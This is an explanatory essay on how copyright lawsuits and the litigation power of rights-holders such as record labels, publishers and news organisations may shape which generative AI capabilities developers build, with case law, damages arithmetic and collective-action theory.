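# How the litigation power of rights-holders shapes which AI capabilities get built

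## Training data, copyright and the question of influence

Generative AI models produce text, images, video, music or software code. Developers train them on very large collections of existing work, much of it under copyright. Since late 2022, copyright owners have sued most of the leading developers. Some of these owners are companies with huge catalogues, permanent legal departments and the right to claim damages that could bankrupt a defendant. Others are individual writers, photographers or programmers who could hardly pay for the opening stages of a case.

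A rights-holder is whoever owns the copyright in a work, often a label, studio or publisher rather than the person who made it. Litigation power is the loss a rights-holder can credibly threaten to impose on a developer by suing. It varies widely among rights-holders, and this may affect which kinds of AI get built. This matters beyond copyright because some AI safety proposals rely on lawsuits, instead of a regulator, to keep developers careful. Developers already face many lawsuits over copyright.

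### How works become training data

Training starts with copying. A developer gathers files, stores them, removes duplicates and junk, and converts the rest into numbers. For a text model, the numbers stand for tokens, which are short pieces of words. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage, and after each attempt the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up, to make the correct token more likely. Developers usually train image generators to remove random noise that they have added to captioned pictures. Video and music models use versions of these two methods.

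Training produces a file of parameters, not an archive of works. Still, a model sometimes retains a passage, picture or tune closely enough to reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. This happens most with material that appears many times in the training data.

A developer copies the same work when downloading or scanning it, when building the dataset, and again in the computer's memory during training. US law gives the owner the exclusive right to make copies, so each copy is an infringement unless a defence applies, even if the public never sees it. In *Translators as Invisible Teachers of AI*, Yamada (2026) calls the practice "appropriation without consumption", meaning that the developer extracts statistical patterns from a work that nobody in the process reads, watches or listens to.

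How developers obtain training files depends a good deal on the type of content. Crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) can collect news articles and photographs from public pages, often with captions describing the photographs. Most books aren't on public web pages, so a developer that wants them in bulk can license them, buy and scan them, or download them from pirate collections known as shadow libraries. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, both scanned purchased books and downloaded pirated ones, according to law professor Jorge Contreras's *AI Copyright Litigation Update* (2026).

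Recorded music is largely held on streaming services that block downloading. A few companies own much of the famous catalogue, and a track usually carries two copyrights, one in the song and one in the recording. YouTube is the main store of video. *More Class Actions Filed Against AI Companies for Copyright Infringement* (Black, 2026) reported class actions, lawsuits brought on behalf of many people with the same claim, alleging that technology companies trained on YouTube videos and pirated books without permission. Programmers, by contrast, upload their code themselves to hosting sites such as GitHub, often under open-source licences that let anyone reuse it on conditions such as keeping the author's name attached.

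Some rights-holders sell access to their work. Nearly twenty media groups have signed licences with OpenAI, according to Columbia Journalism Review's coverage of other publishers' lawsuits.

The person who made a work may have given up the rights to it long before it is used to train a model. Yamada gives the example of freelance translators, who usually sign over the rights in their translations to an agency or its client. Some agencies train their own translation engines on these texts or sell them, and developers separately scrape paired texts from the web. By then the translator has often lost any right to object. Even if translators kept their rights, copyright would protect only the wording of a translation. Their professional value lies mostly in judgement and style, which Yamada argues a model can absorb and the law hardly covers.

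### What rights-holders sue over

Complaints against AI developers tend to combine several claims, three of which would each force a different change on the developer if successful.

A training claim is the allegation that copying works to train a model is itself infringement. In September 2023 the Authors Guild, which represents writers, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had trained its language models on authors' books. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft argue that the models learn from works and do not reproduce them, while the publishers call the training unlicensed copying that yields competing products. If training claims succeed, a developer must license the material or do without it.

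An acquisition claim concerns how the developer got its copies. In May 2026, Elsevier, other book publishers and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. According to beSpacific's *Mark Zuckerberg sued for copyright infringement by Elsevier, book publishers* (2026), they allege that Meta took datasets from shadow libraries by torrenting, which shares files between users' computers. The complaint also challenges the training itself. A developer that loses only on acquisition can buy clean copies and carry on, so such a claim can cost a great deal of money without changing what the next model can do.

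An output claim concerns what the finished product generates. According to Contreras's summary of the case, the New York Times and other news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft object to verbatim outputs as well as to the training. Developers can often address an output claim with filters that block certain requests or results. These filters directly limit what users can do with the model.

Plaintiffs also bring other claims, which the litigation blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World lists in its *Updated Master Chart of Copyright, DMCA and Other Claims in Suits* (2026). These include claims that defendants helped others infringe, removed copyright notices, bypassed technical locks on files (a way to challenge how they acquired the works), and violated trademark and state law.

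### Fair use and what a court can order

Most US developers respond to copyright claims over training with a fair use defence, which allows some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh four statutory factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the copyrighted work; how much of the work the defendant used; and the effect on the work's potential market or value. No factor decides a case by itself.

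The dispute over the purpose of the use is about whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a different end from the original. Developers have done well on this issue. By February 2026 the law firm Morrison Foerster saw a consensus forming among judges that training a general-purpose model is highly transformative, with sharp disagreement on the other issues. On the nature of the work, novelists and songwriters have a stronger case than compilers of facts. The amount used seems to count against developers because they copy whole works, but the US Copyright Office suggested in May 2025, in guidance that does not bind the courts, that this may matter less where a developer has effective guardrails against reproducing the material.

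That leaves market harm, which is the main point of dispute. Everyone accepts that a copy causes such harm when it replaces sales of the original. Rights-holders want courts to count two other harms as well: the loss of licence fees that developers would otherwise have paid for training data, and "market dilution", in which large numbers of machine-made works compete with human ones without copying any of them. Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (2026) shows how far apart judges are on dilution. In June 2025 two federal judges in northern California each ruled for a developer on training with books, but one dismissed the dilution argument and the other thought it possible but unsupported by the plaintiffs' evidence. Rights-holders' influence depends on whether courts count these two harms, because almost any professional creator would then have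 a serious training claim. Otherwise, a developer whose models rarely reproduce their sources is fairly safe.

When a developer loses, the court can award either damages based on the owner's actual loss and the infringer's profits, or statutory damages, which US law sets within a range per work and which the owner can claim without proving any loss. The maximum is $150,000 for each work infringed wilfully. Publishers Weekly's *Authors File New Lawsuit Against AI Companies Seeking More Money* reports that the plaintiffs compared this figure with the payment of about $3,000 per book in a settlement with Anthropic.

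A court can also issue an injunction, an order to stop, though a judge may refuse one if money would repair the harm. It can also order the destruction of infringing copies and the articles used to make them. Whether this power covers trained models is contested. The New York Times, in its 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, asked for the destruction of models that incorporate its articles. Damages make a capability more expensive, but an injunction or destruction order could remove it, at least until the developer trained a replacement.

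### The law outside the United States

Other legal systems rely on written exceptions to copyright. Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive permits commercial text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of work, unless the rights-holder has reserved the use. For material on the public web, the reservation must be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect these opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI and Copyright Case Tracker*, a German court has held that the mining exceptions cover AI training, that an opt-out in ordinary prose is not enough, and that the rights-holder must prove that an opt-out is valid. The plaintiff has appealed to the Federal Supreme Court.

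Japan is more generous to developers. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act allows the use of works for purposes such as information analysis if the aim is not to enjoy the thoughts or sentiments expressed in the work, the use goes no further than the purpose requires, and it does not unreasonably prejudice the owner's interests. Yamada says the provision is widely regarded as one of the most permissive anywhere.

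The UK also has an exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. Many expected a suit by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the maker of an image generator, to settle the position of commercial developers. Getty could not obtain evidence about how the company had trained its model, and in November 2025 the court largely rejected what was left of the case, according to Best Law Firms' *AI's War in the Courtroom*. The ruling did not decide whether training on copyrighted material is lawful in the UK.

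### Where the US cases stand

Most copyright suits against AI companies are in the United States. In mid-September 2025, the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted 51 there and 24 elsewhere in its running *Master List of Lawsuits v. AI* (2024). By late February 2026, its *Latest World Map of Copyright Suits v. AI cos* (2026) showed 85 in the United States and 27 elsewhere. The latest dated US total, from the blog's *Map of Copyright Ltgn v. AI cs in United States* (2026), is 139 as of 31 August 2026.

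That count includes suits that have since settled or been merged with others, so fewer are still pending. Rights-holders in several media continue to file new ones. The blog's *Latest US Map of Copyright Suits v. AI Companies* (2026) added 13 between mid-June and mid-July, including a book publisher's suit against Google, a music company's suits against the chipmaker NVIDIA and the song generator Suno, and an image owner's suit against Stability AI. *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026), from the rights-holders' group the Copyright Alliance, lists eight new suits for November.

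No US appeals court had decided by November 2026 whether training a general-purpose generative model is fair use. The closest decision came on 29 September, when the Third Circuit ruled against Ross Intelligence, a start-up that trained a legal search tool on summaries of court decisions from its rival Westlaw. Circuit Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court also distinguished it from generative AI, but lawyers expect parties in the pending suits to test the reasoning immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

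A widely awaited ruling will come from Sidney Stein, a trial judge in Manhattan, who has the combined cases of the Authors Guild, the New York Times and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide fair use without a trial. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to Rijo (2026), *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. Stein has accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. The US government has supported OpenAI, and Copyhype (2026) reprinted a protest against this by Coke Morgan Stewart, a former deputy head of the US patent office.

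### Who decides what gets built?

Ross closed its platform in 2021 and blamed the cost of defending itself against Thomson Reuters, Westlaw's owner (Brinsa, 2026, *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*). The appeals court ruled five years later, so even a ruling for Ross would not have saved the product. A rights-holder with enough money can evidently stop a small company without a final judgment, and perhaps without a good case. But the lawsuit did not end AI legal research, which Thomson Reuters now sells.

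Whether rights-holders with the means to sue effectively can decide which capabilities get built depends largely on what counts as influence. Here, influence means a change in a developer's data, choice of medium or release decision that would not have happened without a lawsuit or the threat of one.

The strong version of the thesis is that rights-holders' power to sue determines which abilities AI models have. On this view, developers avoid material whose owners could ruin them in court and concentrate on material whose owners are scattered or poor. Supporters would point to code, where models are excellent and the rights-holders are mostly individual programmers who gave broad permissions in advance, and to music, where a few labels hold the rights and are known to sue.

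A more modest view is that lawsuits change what developers pay for data, where they get it and when they release products, but seldom which capabilities they build. A developer pays for a licence, switches to material it may lawfully use, or releases the product a year or two later with some restrictions. Anthropic's settlement fits this view well, since the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books and went on building and selling Claude. On this view, rights-holders still influence both who can afford to compete and when products appear, but a user some years later would find roughly the same range of AI abilities.

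Sceptics doubt that even this much steering is needed to explain the pattern. Models may write code well because computers can run and check it automatically, which gives developers an endless supply of graded practice, and because businesses pay well for software. Music may have lagged because convincing audio was technically hard and the market for it was small. On this account, capabilities would have arrived in much the same order had nobody sued. Rights-holders also generally sue once a product works well enough to threaten them, so lawsuits may cluster around a medium simply because the technology had already succeeded there.

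## What gives a rights-holder litigation power

A record label and an amateur photographer hold the same kind of right under the same US statute, but an AI developer has far more to fear from the label. The label has more litigation power, which is the loss a rights-holder can credibly threaten to impose by suing. That loss includes damages, lawyers' fees, the time of engineers and executives, the forced disclosure of training data and, at worst, a court order to withdraw the product. A developer suffers several of these even if it wins. The threat is credible when the developer believes that the rights-holder would sue, could pay for the case to the end, and could prove enough copying for a court to award a serious sum. Litigation power therefore depends on the developer's estimate, which is usually made before anyone has gone to court and can be wrong.

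### Power, merit and scarcity

An owner can have litigation power without a good case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, thinks developers have the better legal argument about training. It also observes that they are signing as many licences as possible to stave off lawsuits, and it suspects that the existing suits are "an elaborate scramble for leverage in settlement negotiations". If EFF is right on both points, developers are paying owners whom they would beat in court. Conversely, a photographer may have an excellent claim but no money to bring it. Developers also cannot easily find out who is right. For example, EFF thought an appeals court was unlikely to uphold the trial ruling against the legal search start-up Ross Intelligence, but Ross lost its appeal in September 2026.

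Lobbying power is the ability to get the rules changed. In *AI, journalism and the uncertain future of the public square*, a June 2026 speech, New York Times publisher A. G. Sulzberger complained that OpenAI had lobbied the US government for legal immunity. Such a law would remove the litigation power of every owner it covered, however strong their claims.

Some owners can also charge a developer because they control data that it cannot get elsewhere. EFF lists the discussion site Reddit among the sellers in multimillion-dollar licensing deals. Reddit's users wrote the posts, but the company controls access to them. If Congress declared all AI training lawful, Reddit could still charge for a complete and constantly updated feed, while a label whose catalogue anyone can rip from YouTube would lose most of its leverage over developers. Many licences combine access with legal permission. A newspaper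 that signs with an AI company may be selling its archive, a promise not to sue, or both, and the price alone doesn't show which.

### Where the power comes from

The number of works a plaintiff can sue over depends on how many it owns. In UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026) against the song generator Suno, Universal and Sony allege that together they control the great majority of the world's most valuable recordings. A developer that trains on popular music in bulk will almost certainly copy from both companies, and either can then sue over thousands of works at once. If the developer trained on the same number of holiday snapshots, it would copy from thousands of people who could each sue over only a few pictures.

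Labels also have a US trade group, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), that sues on their behalf. It announced suits against Suno and its rival Udio on the same day in June 2024. *Copyright Infringement Cases Against AI Music Services Seek to Stop Unlicensed Use* (RIAA, 2024) describes the cases as "RIAA-managed litigation" with a common set of core allegations, so the labels could use much of the same legal work against both defendants. Groups representing independent labels, music publishers, songwriters and performers sent statements of support for the announcement. News publishers act together much less. Sulzberger told an audience of them that their profession had been "too quiet, too passive and too fragmented" about AI.

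Registration can turn a small claim into a large one. US copyright exists as soon as someone writes or records a work, without registration. But under section 412 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code, an owner generally cannot claim statutory damages or lawyers' fees if the copying began before registration, unless the owner registered within three months of publication. The owner can still seek an injunction or prove an actual loss, which for one photograph among billions may be a few dollars. Congress had stopped requiring registration and meant the rule to encourage it. Record labels register routinely, but few amateur photographers or hobbyist programmers do. Universal and Sony allege that they hold certificates for every recording on their list made since 1972, and that they have filed the schedules that a separate law requires for older ones.

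An owner also has to prove that the developer copied its works, and outsiders can't see the training. Evidence can come from a model's outputs or from records of how the developer obtained its files, and the labels suing Suno have used both. They allege that prompts describing a particular song's subject, genre and vocal style repeatedly led Suno to generate close matches. Suno admits that it downloaded training audio from YouTube with a program called YT-DLP, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026).

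Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add over 61k recordings to Suno lawsuit* (2026) uses the labels' court filing to describe how they identified the recordings Suno used. After months of dispute over access, the labels' experts spent two weeks in a secure room at the offices of Suno's lawyers, making a digital fingerprint of every audio file in the training data. Audible Magic, a company that identifies recordings, compared the fingerprints with its database. Staff then checked the matches by hand, for Sony against registration certificates and for Universal against lists of works from earlier lawsuits. The labels say that Suno trained on millions of their recordings, but they put forward only about 61,000 to avoid delaying the case. Owners may therefore be able to prove copying for far fewer works than a developer copied.

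Rights-holders also need money to litigate. The New York Times had spent over $20 million on its AI lawsuits in two and a half years, Sulzberger said, and most news organisations cannot afford to go to court. The labels first sued Suno in June 2024, and the motions that could decide the case without a trial are currently due in June 2027 (PayAuthors, *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit*, 2026). On that schedule, an owner must be able to pay its lawyers for three years before a judge considers whether the training was fair use. A court may order the loser to pay the winner's fees, which helps poorer owners find a lawyer, but only if the owner registered the copyright in time.

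A rights-holder's reputation for suing affects even developers it has never sued. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI* quotes Suno's lawyers complaining of the "standard playbook of aggregate music rightsholders", in which labels sue over a sample of works and greatly lengthen the list after years of litigation. The complaint shows that a music start-up's lawyers know what to expect. Past suits also make the next one cheaper, as Universal's reuse of its old lists illustrates.

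### What a court can award for each work

Under section 504 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* (2024), an owner who registered in time may choose, at any point before final judgment, to receive statutory damages instead of its actual loss. The court sets a sum it considers just, between $750 and $30,000 per work. The maximum rises to $150,000 if the owner proves wilful infringement, and the minimum falls to $200 if the infringer proves that it had no reason to suspect infringement. According to the Copyright Alliance, an infringer acts wilfully if it knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the possibility. A developer that relied on fair use in good faith will contest wilfulness, so $30,000 may be the more realistic maximum in many AI cases.

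The court makes one award per work, however many times the developer copied it, so using the same song dozens of times in a training run doesn't increase the award. All the parts of a compilation also count as one work, so a publisher suing over an anthology of fifty stories may collect only one award.

The legal scholars Samuelson and Wheatland call the United States an outlier for letting plaintiffs choose statutory damages. They say the law gives courts little guidance on how to set an award within the range, and they document many awards they consider arbitrary or excessive. The top of the ordinary range for wilful infringement is 200 times the bottom. Neither side can predict the award, and that alone gives an owner leverage over a cautious developer.

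The labels have filed two suits against Suno, the first in 2024 over 560 recordings. According to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026), the judge refused to let the labels add 61,026 more but said they could bring a separate case, which they did in September 2026 over 60,202 recordings. The law firm Manatt noted in *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* that the labels originally asked for the full $150,000 per recording. The table shows what Suno would owe if it lost, and a tenth of each sum.

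| Award per recording | 2024 suit: 560 recordings | A tenth of that | 2026 suit: 60,202 recordings | A tenth of that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $750 (minimum) | $420,000 | $42,000 | $45 million | $4.5 million |
| $30,000 (maximum if not wilful) | $16.8 million | $1.7 million | $1.8 billion | $181 million |
| $150,000 (maximum if wilful) | $84 million | $8.4 million | $9.0 billion | $903 million |

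The same arithmetic applies to Udio, which Sony has sued a second time over about 30,000 additional recordings. Complete Music Update's *Sony Music sues Udio for a second time* (2026) put the potential damages at $4.5 billion.

Parties rarely settle at the statutory maximum. At the roughly $3,000 per work that Anthropic agreed to pay for pirated books, the 60,202 recordings would cost Suno about $181 million.

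### The developer's choice

A developer deciding whether to use an owner's works without permission can estimate its expected loss like this:

E = s × (p × n × d + c)

E is the expected loss from going ahead without a licence, s is the chance that the owner sues, and p is the chance that the developer loses if sued. n is the number of works for which the owner can prove copying and claim damages, d is the damages per work, and c is the cost of the defence.

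The developer compares E with V, the profit it expects from the capability before legal costs, and with F, the full price of a licence. F includes the cost of negotiating the licence and of any restrictions that come with it. The developer builds the capability without a licence if E is smaller than both V and F. It buys a licence if F is smaller than both E and V. If E and F are both larger than V, it doesn't build the capability.

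Each source of litigation power raises one or more of these terms. Concentrated ownership, registration and provable copying raise n. Registration also raises d because it makes statutory damages available. Clear evidence raises p. Money, a standing enforcement body and a reputation for suing raise s.

The labels have already sued Suno, so s is 1. This example sets p at 10%, an invented figure, because no court has ruled on Suno's fair use defence and nobody knows its chances. It sets c at $20 million, the amount the New York Times spent as a plaintiff, and assumes that a licence would cost $100 million, which is also an invented figure.

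Suppose Suno puts its chance of losing at 10% in both cases. If it faced only the 2024 suit, its expected loss at the maximum award would be $8.4 million in damages plus $20 million in lawyers' fees, or about $28 million, and going without a licence would be much cheaper than buying one. With the 60,202 recordings of the 2026 suit, the expected loss rises to about $201 million at $30,000 per recording and $923 million at $150,000, so buying the licence would cost less. The expected loss rises because the labels could prove more recordings.

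The break-even probability depends strongly on the number of recordings in the suit. At the maximum award, a developer facing only the 560 recordings should pay $100 million for a licence only if it thinks it has at least a 95% chance of losing. With 60,202 recordings, it should pay once that chance reaches about 1%. At the minimum award of $750 per recording, however, even certain defeat in the larger suit would cost less than the licence. An owner therefore needs a real prospect of awards well above the minimum, as well as a long list of works.

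On these figures, it would make no sense for Suno to give up the capability. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $5.4 billion in June 2026. If that is a rough measure of V, the expected loss from the larger suit, at the maximum award, would exceed the value of the business only if the chance of losing were about 60% or more. When a capability is this valuable, a very large threat is more likely to make a developer pay for a licence than quit, provided someone will sell it one.

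An expected loss of $903 million in damages combines a 90% chance of paying nothing with a 10% chance of owing $9 billion, which Suno could not pay. Damages beyond what a company has add nothing to the threat. If Suno's losses stop at its $5.4 billion valuation, a 10% risk of losing everything is an expected loss of $540 million. Investors with shares in many start-ups may accept that gamble. A company the size of Google could be made to pay the full $9 billion, and would be risking profits from its other businesses. Start-ups may therefore take legal risks that larger companies avoid.

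The labels also allege that Suno broke through YouTube's protection against downloading, a claim that could survive a ruling that the training was fair use. They seek up to $2,500 per act, which would add up to about $150 million if a court counted one act for each of the 60,202 recordings. Suno disputes that the law covers YouTube's protection.

A developer cannot easily reduce n after the fact. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues argue in *Position* (2026) that infringement is complete once a developer makes an unlawful copy, so filtering outputs or making a model unlearn a work does not remove the liability. They assume that unlicensed training infringes copyright. US judges have rejected that premise in some cases, but the point about timing holds wherever a court does find infringement. Developers therefore have most reason to respond to litigation power while they are collecting data,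 before they know whether the product will be worth defending in court.

### Why small groups of owners organise more easily

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives the standard explanation of why some groups defend their interests and others don't. Suppose a lawsuit would cost $20 million and establish a rule worth $100 million in total future licence fees to the owners of a certain kind of work. If three companies owned the works equally, each would gain about $33 million, so any one of them would profit from suing alone. If 100,000 photographers owned them equally, each would gain $1,000. They would all come out ahead if each contributed $200, but each does better still by keeping the $200 and letting the others pay. If everyone reasons this way, nobody sues. Olson called a group like the three companies privileged and one like the photographers latent.

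Court awards fit this argument only partly. A favourable precedent and the caution it causes among developers help every owner, including those who paid nothing towards it. But damages go only to the owners who sue, which gives each of them a private reason to take part. That reward is usually too small to matter for an owner with few works. A novelist with one registered book can win at most $150,000, less than 1% of what the New York Times has spent on litigation.

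Small rights-holders benefit from the lawsuits of large ones. The country musician Tony Justice has brought a proposed class action against Suno that includes a claim that the company evaded YouTube's protection. Judge Saylor allowed Universal and Sony to bring the same claim, and two days later he cited that decision in letting Justice's claim go forward, Music Business Worldwide reported.

Class actions can also solve the problem that Olson described. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom quotes his exception for large groups that have "coercion or some other special device" to make their members act together. In a US class action for damages, a few people sue for everyone with the same claim, and members are included unless they opt out. The lawyers usually work for a share of the winnings, so hardly anyone has to contribute in advance. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated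 books came from such a case. The device works only if a judge agrees that the members' claims are similar enough to decide together, which is easier to show when a developer took all the works from the same place.

Other scholars doubt that size matters as much as Olson thought. The sociologist Pamela Oliver, in *Paradox of group size*, points out that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors, and that empirical studies often find them more active. Congleton (2015), in *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond*, argues that politics, technology and culture also determine which groups can organise. Without audio fingerprinting, for example, even three rich labels would struggle to find their recordings among tens of millions of files. An equally reliable tool for photographs or code would help owners who are now too scattered to act.

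### Three contracts or three million

Concentrated ownership also makes a licence easier to buy. A developer that wants most famous recordings can negotiate with three companies. To license the same number of photographs, it might have to find three million people, agree terms with each and keep paying them. At $1,000 per negotiation, this would cost $3 billion before any photographer was paid. In the formula, concentrated ownership raises the expected loss E but also lowers the part of F that comes from finding and bargaining with owners.

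Concentrated ownership may also raise the price of a licence, because an owner whose catalogue a developer can't do without can hold out for more money or insist on limits to the product. Warner settled with Suno and licensed its music in November 2025, but Universal's and Sony's talks with the company have reportedly stalled. Limits on the product may hurt a developer more than the fee does. UMG Recordings' complaint quotes an early Suno investor who said he probably wouldn't have backed the company if it had had deals with labels, because "they needed to make this product without the constraints". Concentration also carries some legal risk for owners. In its answer to the 2026 suit, Suno pleads copyright misuse, a defence against owners who use their copyrights to gain control that the law doesn't give them.

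Rights-holders are most likely to block a capability when they can do serious harm in court but are too numerous or too divided to sell a licence that covers enough of the material. Even then, a developer may find a substitute, such as works in the public domain or copies it has bought. The most powerful owners are not necessarily the greatest obstacle. When a few strong owners hold the rights, they can make a developer pay and are few enough to negotiate with, so the likely results are a licence, a later release and a more restricted product. When millions of weak owners hold the rights, the developer takes the data without a licence.

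The scores below are rough judgements about US owners in five media. Most media include both strong and weak owners, so developers can face very different levels of risk within a single industry.

| | Music | Images and video | Books | News | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | A few labels hold most famous recordings | A few studios own famous characters; millions own the rest | Many authors, several large publishers | Thousands of publishers, a few of them rich | Millions of programmers and companies |
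| Enforcement body | Strong | Strong for studios, weak for photographers | Moderate | Weak | Very weak |
| Registration | Routine | Routine for studios, rare for individuals | Common for commercial titles | Uneven | Rare |
| Provable copying | High, through fingerprints and download records | High for characters, low for ordinary pictures | Low in outputs, high if pirated | Moderate, through quoted passages | Moderate, but permissive licences weaken claims |
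| Money to sue | Ample | Ample for studios, little for individuals | Ample for publishers; authors need class actions | Ample for a few | Little for most individual owners |
| Reputation for suing | Very strong | Strong for studios | Moderate | Moderate for the largest | Weak |
| Prediction | Large companies hold back; products end up licensed and restricted | Developers train freely on ordinary pictures but block famous characters | Training continues, but with bought copies instead of pirated ones | Large publishers get licences, small ones get little, and models change hardly at all | Developers use public code early and freely |

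## What would show that lawsuits change what gets built

The predictions for the five media describe what developers would do if fear of lawsuits drove their choices, but developers might do the same things for other reasons. A company that licenses music may fear a lawsuit from the labels, or it may want better recordings than it can find online. Telling these motives apart requires asking what the company would have done if nobody could have sued it.

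Steering is the influence of lawsuits, or the threat of them, on an AI system's data, medium or release. Threats count because a company may drop a project when its lawyers expect a suit, and that project will never appear in a court file. The evidence for steering is always indirect, since nobody can observe what would have been built without the lawsuit or threat.

### Three decisions, four effects

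The first decision is which data to train on. *AI needs better data than the law allows* (Shcherbakov, Dalaud and Peukert, 2025) examined LAION-5B, a public collection of nearly six billion captioned web images. Fewer than 0.01% were clearly licensed for unrestricted use, which would leave a strictly cautious developer with under 600,000 images. Filtering by licence also severely biased the remaining data, so caution about data can make a model worse as well as more expensive.

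A developer with limited staff and computing power must also decide which modality, or kind of content, to work on first. It then decides whether to release the model, to whom, with what restrictions, and how much to disclose about it. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), legal uncertainty has led AI companies to share less about their training data, which makes it harder for outsiders to do safety research.

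A lawsuit blocks a capability if the developer never releases it, and delays it if the developer releases it later than it otherwise would have. It redirects the developer if it leads them to build something similar from other data or restrict what users can do. It may also only make the same product more expensive. A developer that pays for songs it would have used anyway ends up with the same model, so a higher price alone doesn't change what gets built. But if a start-up can't afford the price, the lawsuit effectively blocks it from building the model.

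The evidence needed also depends on whether the claim concerns one company or the whole field. The suit against Ross Intelligence, for example, blocked only one company's product. Delay is the hardest effect to establish because doing so requires estimating when the product would otherwise have appeared.

### Other reasons for the same pattern

Music generators may have come after image generators because music is harder to generate. A three-minute song at CD quality contains about eight million measurements per channel, while a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains about 790,000 numbers. Developers compress both before training, which narrows the gap, but a song also has to keep its key, rhythm and structure for minutes. This difficulty is a good explanation of why image generators came first, but it doesn't explain why a developer would pay for music it could have copied, since licensed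 recordings are no easier to model.

Demand for music tools may also have looked small when developers were choosing a medium, and they could reasonably have guessed that pictures, text and code would sell better. Demand turned out to be considerable. Several years later, Suno had annual revenue of about $200 million when it raised money at a valuation of $2.45 billion, according to *What Suno's $2.45B raise tells us about the real tradeoff* (2026), an investor's blog post relaying a TechCrunch report.

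Some founders think it is wrong to train on people's work without asking, and would license music even if no label could sue. Public statements are poor evidence of this motive, because a company that fears a lawsuit also has reason to present its caution as respect for artists.

Finally, a developer may want private data that its rivals can't copy. This could explain deals like Reddit's, but not licences for works that anyone can download. Competition can also explain secrecy, since a company may hide its list of training data from competitors as much as from rights-holders.

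None of these explanations rules out steering. Technical difficulty and weak demand reduce V, the profit a developer expects from a capability. When V is low, a modest legal threat can be enough to stop a project, though the same threat might not affect a more valuable one. So evidence that music looked like a small market doesn't show that lawsuits made no difference.

### Five tests

One test is to find a company that treated two media differently. Stability AI, for example, licensed recordings for its music generator but scraped pictures for its image generator. Ethics is a poor explanation for the difference, since the same managers would have had to object to copying songs but not pictures. The comparison can't rule out other differences between the media, such as the availability of a ready-made dataset.

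Another test is whether developers changed course around the time of a suit or ruling. Suits are poor markers because, as the sceptics point out, they tend to follow a product's success. Rulings are better, especially surprising ones, because they give every company new information on the same day, and the state of the technology rarely determines when they come. But companies may have acted earlier on their lawyers' advice. Secrecy about training data can also delay suits, so their dates may not show when developers made the decisions that provoked them. *Copyright issues at OpenAI and other AI startups are ramping up* (Mathews, 2024) reports that Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for licensed training data, said there would be many more lawsuits if developers' datasets came out.

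Internal documents can reveal motives directly. Plaintiffs obtain them through discovery, in which each side of a US lawsuit must hand over documents and data. This is how they got Meta's internal messages about pirated books. A message in which a manager cancels a project for fear of a suit would be the best evidence that litigation changed what got built. But discovery covers only companies that were sued, and most of those went ahead with their projects. If a developer quietly gave up on a music model, nobody has reason to sue it, so its records stay private. Lawyers' advice also usually stays confidential, and the public mostly sees the passages that one side chose to quote.

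Settlements sometimes require changes to a product. If a service removes a feature on the day it settles, the lawsuit very probably caused the removal. But the company may have accepted the change in return for something it wanted, such as a licence, and the full terms are rarely public. A settlement also comes after the developer has chosen its medium and data, so it is mainly evidence of how lawsuits affect what gets released.

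The last test compares countries. If fear of US courts holds developers back, those in Japan, where the law permits most training, should have built the missing capabilities sooner or with more data. Such a lead would support the steering thesis, unless differences in money or talent could explain it. Finding no difference would prove little, because a Japanese company that sells in the United States still has to consider US courts, and an American company can train abroad. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that Getty's UK claim over Stability AI's training did not proceed because of where the training had taken place.

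### Napster and the interviews

Researchers have tried to measure how earlier copyright suits affected technology. Napster, launched in 1999, let people copy songs from one another's computers. Record labels sued, and in 2000 a US court ordered it to stop the exchange of their music. For *Copyright and innovation* (2012), the law professor Michael Carrier interviewed 31 chief executives, founders and vice-presidents from technology companies, record labels and venture capital firms. He concluded that the ruling reduced innovation, pushed file sharing underground and left a venture capital "wasteland" in digital music.

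Interviewees described several ways that lawsuits, and the threat of them, changed what got built. One founder said his service could block close to 100% of the files the labels listed, but the industry insisted on 100%. Another had offered the labels a blank cheque. Rights-holders threatened to sue some executives personally and warned one that his defence would cost $15 million to $20 million. A label official agreed that unclear law was holding innovation back.

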